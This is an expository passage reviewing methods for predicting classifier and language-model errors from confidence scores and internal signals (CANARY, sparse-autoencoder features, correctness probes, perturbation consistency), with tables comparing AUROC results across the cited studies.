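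Agarwal and colleagues also use self-repair to explain why removing one layer usually did little while removing several did much more. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing the sign-related part of a single feed-forward layer's output lowered the lead on determinants by at most 0.46, while removing it from five layers together lowered the lead by 2.52. Most of this gap can be explained without self-repair, and the figures mainly show that many layers contribute to the lead. If the other four layers each had an effect as large as the second-largest, 0.42, the five effects would add up to 2.14.

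A detector doesn't have to identify which component caused an error. A component's direct contribution could predict mistakes even if removing the component changed nothing. The objection matters more for explanations, because direct contributions alone can't establish, for example, that a model gave an unsupported answer because it didn't use a document.

The sign study also has data on whether contributions differ between right and wrong answers, although this was not its main question. For each model, the table gives one late feed-forward layer's average contribution to a minus sign in the determinant task.

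| Model and layer | When minus was wrong | When minus was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 58 | 2.18 | 4.56 |
| Llama, layer 79 | 1.13 | 2.76 |
| Mistral, layer 39 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, layer 75 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| Phi, layer 39 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In Qwen and Phi, the layer contributes the same amount to right and wrong signs, so its contribution alone can't be used to tell them apart. In the other three models, it contributes less to wrong signs. This may be because wrong signs have smaller total leads, which the ordinary margin would already show. The difference would help only if it remained among signs with the same total lead, and the researchers did not match cases that way.

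Their attempts to change the signs suggest that these late layers respond to the choice of sign more than to its correctness. They took the direction that separates minus from plus and subtracted it from these layers' outputs. On determinants, this reversed 35% of Llama's wrong minus signs, but also 131 of 138 correct ones. It reversed none of 72 correct plus signs. In Phi, it reversed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs. When the researchers decoded the running sum after each layer, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of Phi's layers in 97% of cases, the highest share of the five models. But in direct logit attribution, the contributions to that lead were spread fairly evenly over many late layers.

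## Signals in the internal state that the score does not carry

The contributions described in the last two sections add up to a logit or a probability, but a network's activations can also contain information about errors that does not appear in any such sum. For example, a final feature that responds to blur could help predict mistakes even if its weight is zero for every class.

Most real signals mix information that the score already reflects with information that it leaves out. An error detector that uses internal activations measures both, but only the left-out information can improve on the score.

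### Distance from correctly classified examples

Shin and Kim built a detector called CANARY for image classifiers. It checks whether an image's final features resemble those of images that the network correctly assigned to the same class. The network itself needs no further training. CANARY works as follows:

1. It takes the final features of all the training images that the network classified correctly and finds the directions in which they vary most, a technique called principal component analysis. It removes the top 512 directions and keeps the rest, called the residual. ViT-B/16 has 768 final features, so 256 dimensions remain.
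2. It compares the new image's residual with those of the correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and records the distance to the 100th closest.
3. It converts this distance and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to percentiles, using correctly classified images held out from training. The typicality s_r is the share of those images with a larger distance, and s_m is the share whose MSP is no higher.
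4. It combines the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. The weight w is the one that gives the best AUROC on ordinary held-out images.

An invented example shows how much the weight matters. Two images have the same MSP (s_m = 0.4), but one is typical of its predicted class (s_r = 0.7) and the other is not (s_r = 0.02).

| | w = 0.95 | w = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the typical image | −0.89 | −0.75 |
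| Score of the unusual image | −1.07 | −1.82 |
| s_m at which the typical image would score as low as the unusual one | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Being unusual lowers the second image's combined score about as much as a drop in MSP from the 40th percentile to the 33rd would, at the weight of 0.95 that the procedure chose for ViT-B/16. At the weight of 0.70 chosen for EfficientNet-B4, another image classifier, the effect is the same as a drop from the 40th percentile to the 9th.

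CANARY's use of percentiles may also explain why it avoids the loss that Gogulapati saw after adding a feature distance to MSP. The MSPs of confident predictions were almost identical on Gogulapati's scale, whereas percentiles spread them out evenly.

### Most of the distance signal repeats MSP

Shin and Kim tested how much each part of the detector mattered. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 0.056. Changing the distance measure made a difference of 0.015, and changing the method of removing directions made a difference of 0.021. When they added MSP, the advantage of comparing with the predicted class shrank to about 0.002 on every network.

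Their explanation is that the distance and MSP mostly measure the same thing. An image far from typical beagles is often close to another class, which already makes its MSP low. A signal can therefore predict errors well by itself and still add almost nothing to the score.

Comparing with the predicted class matters more on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. This comparison still improved on MSP for every network there, while comparing with all classes helped less and made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16.

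Removing the main directions of variation, the first step of CANARY, matters much less than Shin and Kim's argument for it suggests. When they varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on the five main networks, although they write that a detector can avoid repeating MSP only by removing these directions. They explain that MSP makes the class information redundant whether or not the detector removes it. If so, a plain distance within the predicted class would do nearly as well, and the experiments don't show that the useful information is specifically in the residual. The last layer also uses the residual, because a last layer with full rank ignores no part of the features.

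Another version used a sparse autoencoder in the first step, so the residual was whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The distance alone then had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.747 for the standard version. The autoencoder uses different features for different images, which probably makes distances between two images of the same class less meaningful.

Some of what CANARY adds may be information about the predicted class. Classes whose residuals are more spread out also have higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. An image assigned to such a class will tend to have a larger distance and so a lower score. Adjusting MSP separately for each class might therefore achieve part of the same gain, but none of the 19 comparison methods in Shin and Kim makes this adjustment.

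### The size of CANARY's gains

The main experiment evaluates five networks on each of 77 sets of altered or unusual images, for a total of 385 tests. Of these sets, 75 apply 15 types of corruption at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the smallest area possible at the network's accuracy. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 tests by this measure and in 379 by AUROC. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of MSP.

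The average gains were small. The table shows AUROC for three of the networks.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | MSP, altered images | CANARY, altered images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

The gain was larger on some image sets. For the Swin-B network, AUROC on the renditions rose from 0.820 to 0.839. But on ImageNet-A, where a better score would be especially useful, ViT-B/16 improved only from 0.684 to 0.687, and ResNet-50 stayed close to guessing, going from 0.554 to 0.556.

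The count of 382 out of 385 is good evidence that CANARY is safe to add, but not that it helps much. With w between 0.70 and 0.95, the combined score stays close to MSP, and the tests are closely related, since 375 of them use the same photographs with different corruptions. Combining signals isn't always safe, though. In the same tests, SIRC, an earlier method that adds the size of a residual to the softmax score without comparing the residual to the predicted class, lowered AUROC by up to 0.039.

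CANARY helped most where MSP was weakest, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To check that this wasn't just a difference between network designs, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the final stage of training. On ordinary images, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 in one version and 0.865 in the other. On altered images, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.08 points in the better version and 0.42 points in the weaker one. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects, the gains were about zero in the better version and 1.04 points in the weaker one. A developer could therefore use MSP's performance on ordinary images to estimate whether CANARY is worth the extra work. But the two versions also have different final features, so MSP's quality may not be the only cause.

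The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100. CANARY gained 0.44 points on one network and 0.11 on another, although MSP's average AUROC on the altered images was only about 0.79. A detector called fDBD, which measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes, did better on both networks, but it scored up to 0.066 lower than MSP on the ImageNet networks.

### Right and wrong answers in the same confidence band

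CANARY looks for any unusual final features. A more direct approach is to look for internal differences between right and wrong answers that have similar confidence. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as they answered four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The study searched for differences on half of the 14,042 questions and kept the other half for testing.

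They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four answer probabilities. Answers in the lowest quarter of entropies counted as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, while the middle half was left out. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the running sum at each layer into features, and made two comparisons for every feature:

- uncertain right answers against confident right answers, to find features linked to uncertainty
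- confident wrong answers against confident right answers, to find features linked to errors.

A feature counted as linked if its activation was higher in the uncertain or wrong group and the difference was statistically significant.

| Feature group | Linked to uncertainty | Linked to errors | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-only | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
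| Error-only | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The error-only features look useful for detecting confident errors, but some may only track uncertainty. The confident band covers a quarter of all answers, so confidence still varies within it. If the wrong answers in the band tend to have slightly higher entropy than the right ones, such a feature could pass the test for errors. Patel and colleagues did not match individual answers by entropy.

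### What happens when features are suppressed

Patel and colleagues next tested whether the features affect the models' answers. They suppressed a feature by setting its activation to zero at the last token of the prompt and removing only its contribution from the running sum. They tested up to five features per layer from each group.

Suppressing an error-only feature usually had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, this was true of 68% of the 137 features tested, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. In Gemma, the average change was −0.01 points.

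Suppressing one particular uncertainty-only feature in Llama's last layers lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, and the largest drop from a single feature in Gemma was 8.7 points. Only some of these features are essential, although the paper describes the whole group that way. From the 160 tested in Llama, the researchers picked 63 whose suppression reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together lowered average entropy by 0.38 and hardly changed accuracy.

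They selected mixed features by the same rule, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma, and suppressed them together on the test questions.

| Suppressed features | Llama, accuracy | Llama, average entropy | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random features | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Selected mixed features | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

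The accuracy gains are about 77 more right answers out of 7,021 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. They also depend on how the features are selected. When Llama's mixed features were chosen only for reducing entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

The 75% drop in Llama's entropy is not clearly an improvement, because the wrong answers also became more confident. About 2,600 answers were still wrong, and even if every right answer now had zero entropy, the wrong ones could average at most 0.55, well below the earlier average for all answers. A system that rejects uncertain answers might therefore catch fewer errors. The experiment did not measure how well entropy ranked the answers after suppression.

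### Why the error-only features do so little

A feature can be more active in wrong answers without causing them. Suppose a feature responds to legal vocabulary and the model often gets legal questions wrong. The feature would correlate with errors, but suppressing it wouldn't improve the model's knowledge of law. Other features may contain the same information, so that removing one at a time changes little. Because the researchers intervened only at the last token, later layers could also still get the information from earlier tokens.

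Some error-only features may be false positives. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. If 5% of irrelevant features pass the test by chance, about 5,100 tests would be enough to produce all 255 error-only features in Llama. Llama's autoencoders have about a million features in total, although many are probably active too rarely to pass.

The labels were also unstable. The researchers repeated the search with a looser threshold, dividing all the answers at the median entropy.

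| Feature group | Kept its label, Llama | Kept its label, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-only | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Error-only | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Mixed | 90.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the error-only features became mixed. This is partly because a feature counts as error-only when it has a significant link to errors but not to uncertainty, and there may have been too few answers to detect the second link. For example, a feature with p-values of 0.03 for errors and 0.08 for uncertainty is error-only, but it becomes mixed if the larger groups of answers lower the second p-value to 0.04. Mixed features have already passed both tests, so their labels are less likely to change when the researchers add more answers.

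Only about 19 of Llama's 255 error-only features kept that label under the looser threshold, which produced about 89 such features in all, most of them new. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter threshold gives the cleanest examples, so the lack of effect from suppressing them is real. They may be right about that, but it doesn't show that these features form a separate group that contains information about errors and not about uncertainty.

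Classifiers trained on the error-only features also predicted correctness at close to chance. That test used all the answers, but the researchers had found these features among confident ones. Testing only confident answers would show more directly whether the features can identify confident errors.

### Three features against plain entropy

The mixed features predicted correctness much better. In Llama, a classifier using only three of them, from layer 18 of 32, had an AUROC of 0.787 on the test questions. The entropy of the model's output alone did slightly better, at 0.805, but the features are available earlier, before the model has computed the answer.

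In the paper's main result, these features raise accuracy from 62% to 81% when the model answers only 53% of the questions. The table shows how accuracy changes as the system requires a higher predicted chance of being right before it answers.

| Rule for answering | Questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| Predicted chance of at least 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
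| Predicted chance of at least 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Predicted chance of at least 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| Predicted chance of at least 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |
| The model may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |

At 52.8% coverage, the system rejects about 1,980 wrong answers and 1,330 right ones. Patel and colleagues compare it only with the model's own choice of "I don't know". They didn't test a rule based on entropy, which might have done as well or better at the same coverage, since entropy had the higher AUROC. They also didn't combine the three features with entropy, so the result doesn't show that the features contain anything the output lacks. Some overlap with entropy is likely, because the features are by definition linked to uncertainty.

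### Probes for correctness

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels for which answers are right. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, so it can combine many weak signals. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, each with a right or wrong answer from the dataset. The probe used the activations at the answer's last token to predict whether the answer was right.

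AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.97 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. In four models, the researchers compared the probes with output-based scores. One of these scores, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The table shows three of the four models.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
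| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

An even simpler rule worked about as well as a trained probe. The researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions chosen for their relation to the labels, then averaged the right answers and the wrong answers separately. If a new answer is at distance d₁ from the average right answer and d₂ from the average wrong one, its score is

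e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

For distances of 2 and 3, this is 0.73. In nine models, the rule was within 0.02 of a probe trained on the same reduced activations. It needs few labels. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC available with the full data. Single features from a sparse autoencoder did far worse. In GPT-2, none explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while probes explained more than 35%. This fits the weak results for individual features in Patel and colleagues' study, although that study used different models and layers.

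The distance rule's large lead over output scores was specific to TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues compared the rule with P(True) in Qwen2-7B on three other datasets, covering science questions, factual claims and common sense.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Science | Factual claims | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distance rule | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

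A model that has learned one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA targets can be confident in the wrong answer, so its output scores can fail to flag the error. On the other datasets, the output scores were almost as good as the internal signal, and Cho and colleagues say they are not claiming that internal signals are better in general.

The probes' performance also depended on their training data. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which means they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones, but a probe trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The directions learned from TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles. Training on several datasets at once raised AUROC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, but barely helped the three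 GPT-2 models.

This makes it hard to know what a TruthfulQA probe detects. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, so length doesn't explain the TruthfulQA probe's performance. The TruthfulQA probe had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it hadn't seen. But the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular myths, and a probe could partly be learning what those myths have in common. That would help explain why the probe transfers poorly to datasets with other kinds of errors.

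Changing the activations along the probe's direction affected what the models wrote. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations towards "correct" lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore plays some part in producing answers, though it isn't a universal measure of truth.

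### Predicting errors in the model's own answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* when they tried to predict whether a model's own answer would be right. Gemma 3 27B answered difficult four-option factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The researchers recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, after it had processed the options but before it answered. The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option. The paper also reports 0.81 for the model's confidence on a separate set of calibration questions, so 0.62 may understate how well its confidence ranks answers.

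The three language-model studies differ in what the internal signal had to predict.

| | Cho and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Right and wrong answers from a dataset | The model's own choices | The model's own choices |
| Point of measurement | After the answer | Before the answer | Before the answer |
| Questions | Common misconceptions | Exam questions | Difficult facts |
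| AUROC of the internal signal | 0.80–0.97 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of output scores | 0.44–0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Judging supplied answers is easier than judging the model's own, because many of the wrong supplied answers are ones the model would never choose. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can easily have different activations for "Sydney" than for "Canberra". When the model picks its own answer, these easy cases disappear, leaving errors where it was mistaken or had to guess.

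An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A model answers 100 questions with two options each. It knows the answer to 70, believes the wrong answer to 10, and guesses on 20, getting half of those right. Its internal signal is 1 for an option it believes is true, −1 for one it believes is false, and 0 when it has no idea. If a researcher supplies all 200 options, the signal separates the right options from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. For the 100 options the model chooses, the AUROC is only 0.69, because the 10 mistaken beliefs have the same signal as the 70 correct ones, and the wrong guesses have the same signal as the right guesses.

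When the activations are measured also matters. After a supplied answer, a probe only has to classify a statement that is already in the text. Before the model answers, the activations must contain information about both which option it will choose and whether that option is right, and some of that information may only appear in later steps. The experiments also differed in model, questions and probe training, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

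A weak probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Kumaran and colleagues had 1,999 questions for this analysis, which is few for a probe with thousands of inputs. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, adding dimensions sometimes made the predictions much worse. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The 0.59 is what one kind of probe could extract, and a better one might find more.

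Gemma's activations contained information that its output lacked about whether the model would choose to answer. The researchers gave it the same questions with a fifth option that let it abstain. Activations recorded earlier, without that option, predicted when it would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.75 even after the researchers accounted for all four answer probabilities, the gap between the top two, their entropy, and the model's own rating of its confidence in words. The part of the correctness probe's prediction that the two confidence measures didn't explain did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

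Kumaran and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added it to the running sum or subtracted it on 500 new questions. At the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions, with 59.2% accuracy. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93%, and accuracy fell only to 53.7%.

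## Testing whether internal signals add anything to the score

A signal can separate right from wrong predictions well and still be useless to someone who already has the confidence score. To find out whether it adds anything, one compares right and wrong predictions of the same class that have nearly the same score and checks whether the signal still separates them. The signal adds information only if

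P(correct | score, signal) ≠ P(correct | score)

for a substantial share of predictions. The left side is the share of right predictions among those with the same score and signal value. The right side is the share among all those with the same score.

### A strong signal that adds nothing and a weaker one that helps

Suppose a calibrated classifier predicts the same class 2,000 times, 1,000 times with a score of 0.9 and 1,000 times with a score of 0.3. Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, label each prediction's final features as typical or unusual.

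| Score | Label | A: right | A: wrong | A: share right | B: right | B: wrong | B: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | typical | 810 | 90 | 90% | 720 | 40 | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | unusual | 90 | 10 | 90% | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| 0.3 | typical | 30 | 70 | 30% | 240 | 280 | 46.2% |
| 0.3 | unusual | 270 | 630 | 30% | 60 | 420 | 12.5% |

By itself, A has an AUROC of 0.75 and B has 0.70. But A's label is a noisy copy of the score. A labels 90% of high-scoring predictions and 10% of low-scoring ones as typical, whether they are right or wrong. Among predictions with the same score, A's AUROC is therefore 0.50, while B's is still 0.70. The score alone has an AUROC of 0.813. Adding A leaves this unchanged, and adding B raises it to 0.875.

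*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar reversal in two language models. Li, Ma and Wang trained a detector on information available outside the network: the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a probe on internal activations and measured the change in AUROC. In one task, the models named catalogue identifiers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error was an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

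| Model and task | Outside information | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe was stronger on identifiers but added less there. This is partly a ceiling effect, since an AUROC of 0.989 can rise by only 0.011. Qwen's gains on the two tasks are similar as a share of the possible gain, at about 14% and 16%.

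An ideal combination of the score and an internal signal can't rank predictions worse than the score alone, because it could ignore the signal. When Gogulapati's AUROC fell after he added a feature distance to MSP, the fault was therefore in how he combined them, and the distance may still have contained something useful. Comparing predictions within narrow bands of the score avoids this problem because nothing has to be combined, but the bands need to be narrower than the quarter of all answers that Patel and colleagues used. If a signal's advantage falls when it is combined with the score, that can show that the two overlap. Shin and Kim found that signals measuring how well the features separate the classes add little to MSP, which already reflects that separation.

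### What a changed label implies about the margin

Kalita and Singh tested the popular idea that a prediction is more trustworthy if it survives small changes to the image. They made six altered copies of each image, using a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a mild blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of label stability, which is the share of copies that keep the original label, and one minus the average change in MSP. This signal comes from rerunning the network rather than from its activations, but the same test applies.

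They first proved that the label can change only if the margin is small compared with the movement of the logits. Suppose the network predicts class k, and class j catches up with it after the image changes. If Δₖ and Δⱼ are the changes in the two logits, then

zⱼ + Δⱼ ≥ zₖ + Δₖ

Rearranging gives Δⱼ − Δₖ ≥ zₖ − zⱼ. The right side is at least the margin m, because m is the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. The left side is at most |Δⱼ| + |Δₖ|. For any numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side exceeds the left by (a − b)². Therefore

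m ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δₖ| ≤ √2 √(Δⱼ² + Δₖ²) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the displacement, the list of changes in all the logits, and ‖Δ‖ is its length. The cat image in the first section had logits of 3, 2 and 1, so its margin was 1. A displacement must have a length of at least 1/√2 = 0.71 to change that label. The displacement (−0.5, 0.5, 0) has exactly this length and produces a tie at 2.5.

A label change thus depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on the displacement. This leads to Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition. If displacement is independent of correctness among images with the same original logits, then

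P(correct | logits, consistency) = P(correct | logits)

and no error score that uses both can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone. Consistency can help only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move differently.

### Consistency at a fixed margin

The experiments covered 201 evaluations in five groups. In the first two groups, the researchers kept the layers of a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new last layer.

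| Group | Evaluations | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, fixed layers | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, fixed layers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

For the convolutional networks in the first row, consistency was 0.057 below MSP (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

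A weaker signal could still add information, as detector B did, so the comparison at a fixed margin matters more. Kalita and Singh sorted the predictions in each of the first 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within these groups, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.515 for the average length of the displacement and 0.535 for label stability. Adding both to a model based on the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

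This is good evidence that consistency was redundant for most predictions. The evidence is weaker for the most confident predictions, because the analysis included only groups with at least five errors and five correct predictions. Each group had about 100 images, so those with the largest margins probably often had too few errors to be included.

A stable prediction can also be wrong, since a network can make the same mistake on every copy. One eye-scan classifier recognised only 12% of scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina that were rare in its training data. Its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as its other predictions.

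One score based on altered copies did beat MSP on the CIFAR-10 networks. Averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the original probabilities, while counting disagreements adds a noisier measure of the same thing. The result doesn't contradict the redundancy condition, because MSP isn't necessarily the best score that can be computed from the logits.

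### Noise and attacks

The redundancy condition should fail when something, such as added noise, has distorted the original logits. Blurring an image removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably a response to the noise. On noisy images, consistency ranked errors better than the margin did.

Consistency also helped with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier choose a wrong class with high confidence. In a mix of ordinary and weakly attacked images, consistency had an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting errors, compared with 0.32 for MSP. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can avoid it, but in the experiments, avoiding it made most attacks fail.

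The gain on noisy images depended on training with the same kind of noise. A detector that combined confidence and consistency gained 0.13 in AUROC when it had trained on labelled images with that noise, but only 0.009 when it had trained on clean images alone and 0.002 when it had trained on every kind of damage except noise. On blurred images, adding the consistency features made a detector trained on the other kinds of damage perform worse. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of the damage in advance.

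### Two audio deepfake detectors

In an August 2026 audit of two audio deepfake detectors, which classify speech recordings as genuine or fake, the smaller detector's confidence predicted its errors better than its internal activations did. On ordinary errors from a familiar collection of recordings, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.95, while the best internal signal reached only 0.66. This contradicted the audit's hypothesis that confidence would be uninformative about errors and internal activations would do better.

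The original analysis included only successful attacks. An attack succeeds when it pushes the output across the decision boundary, and confidence depends on that same output. Selecting successful attacks therefore biased the analysis against confidence.

Confidence failed on a new collection of recordings, where most errors were genuine speech that the detectors classified as fake. The table compares AUROC over all recordings with AUROC within the true class that had most of the errors.

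| Detector and recordings | Errors | AUROC, all recordings | AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller detector, familiar | 102 | 0.947 | 0.893 |
| Smaller detector, new | 766 | 0.656 | 0.339 |
| Larger detector, familiar | 7 | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| Larger detector, new | 576 | 0.866 | 0.582 |

An AUROC of 0.339 means the smaller detector tended to be more confident when it rejected genuine speech than when it accepted it. The overall figure of 0.656 didn't reflect this because confidence also differed between genuine and fake recordings. But a user doesn't know the true class, so the matched-score test has to group recordings by predicted class.

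The larger detector shows how an internal signal can appear to add more than it does. On the new recordings, the detector got 28.7% of its decisions wrong, while a probe on its final features separated genuine from fake speech with an AUROC of 0.996. Moving the decision threshold to a value chosen on separate recordings cut the error rate to 4.2%, because the score already ranked nearly all the recordings correctly. The probe's high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the features contained information missing from the output.

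### A signal that passes the test

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) gives an example of an internal signal that predicts errors much better than the model's outputs do. VGGT is a network that estimates camera positions and three-dimensional shapes from photographs. Its camera estimates were badly wrong for 35% of 903 difficult pairs of photographs. A probe on its activations predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's own confidence and 0.777 for a classifier trained on all of its outputs.

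They then divided the pairs into quarters by confidence.

| Quarter | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Most confident | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Confidence still varies within the most confident quarter, but it ranked failures there only slightly better than chance, so this variation can't explain the probe's success. The figures for that quarter are uncertain because it contained only about 14 failures. In the more confident half, which contained about 55 failures, the probe scored 0.900 and confidence scored 0.699.

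VGGT's confidence was an easier score to beat than MSP. MSP comes from the logits that decide the class, while VGGT's confidence applies to individual points in the scene, and VGGT outputs no confidence for its camera estimates. The probe worked only for some kinds of failure. On a set of indoor photographs, it detected errors in camera orientation with an AUROC of 0.795, but it did slightly worse than chance on a set of failures that were mostly errors in the direction of camera movement.

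An internal signal can also add more when confident answers are often wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests probes on the half of items that each language model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident judgments were wrong, two types of probe beat the model's confidence by medians of 0.18 and 0.30 in AUROC. On datasets where 17% to 26% were wrong, probes had little left to add.

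### Trained detectors and untrained scores

A probe is trained on labelled errors, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses no labels. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a second detector trained on the model's outputs using the same labels. Lu and colleagues' attribution detector still needs this comparison.

The second detector must also have access to everything useful in the output. Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues included that text, the gain from internal activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing token probabilities and repeated answers increased the gain, but only because the comparison was weaker, and the complete detector got worse.

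Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained two error estimators for an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. One estimator used the detector's outputs, and the other used the outputs plus internal features. Adding the features improved the ranking of errors in 15 of 16 conditions. It helped in all 16 for badly placed boxes, duplicate boxes and boxes around background, but in only two for boxes whose sole fault was the wrong class. This suggests that class scores already contain most of the features' information about confusion between classes. Adding the features lowered the average squared error of the estimated error probabilities in only four conditions.

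### Few errors at high confidence

An additional signal is most useful if it catches confident errors, but an accurate model makes few of them. Each of Kalita and Singh's evaluations had about 600 predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, and only 15 of them were wrong. On these high-MSP predictions, consistency had an average AUROC of 0.692 and the margin had 0.773. With 15 errors, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a single evaluation could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. Averaging over many evaluations reduces this uncertainty, but by less if the evaluations share images.

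Researchers can guard against this by setting a minimum number of errors in advance. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, required at least 30 wrong answers in the test data. The model got 94% of one set of arithmetic problems right, leaving only 21 wrong answers, so Kirin collected a larger set.

### Question difficulty and topic

A probe can predict errors by detecting hard questions or unfamiliar topics. This helps decide which questions to pass to a person, but it can't show which of two answers to the same question is wrong.

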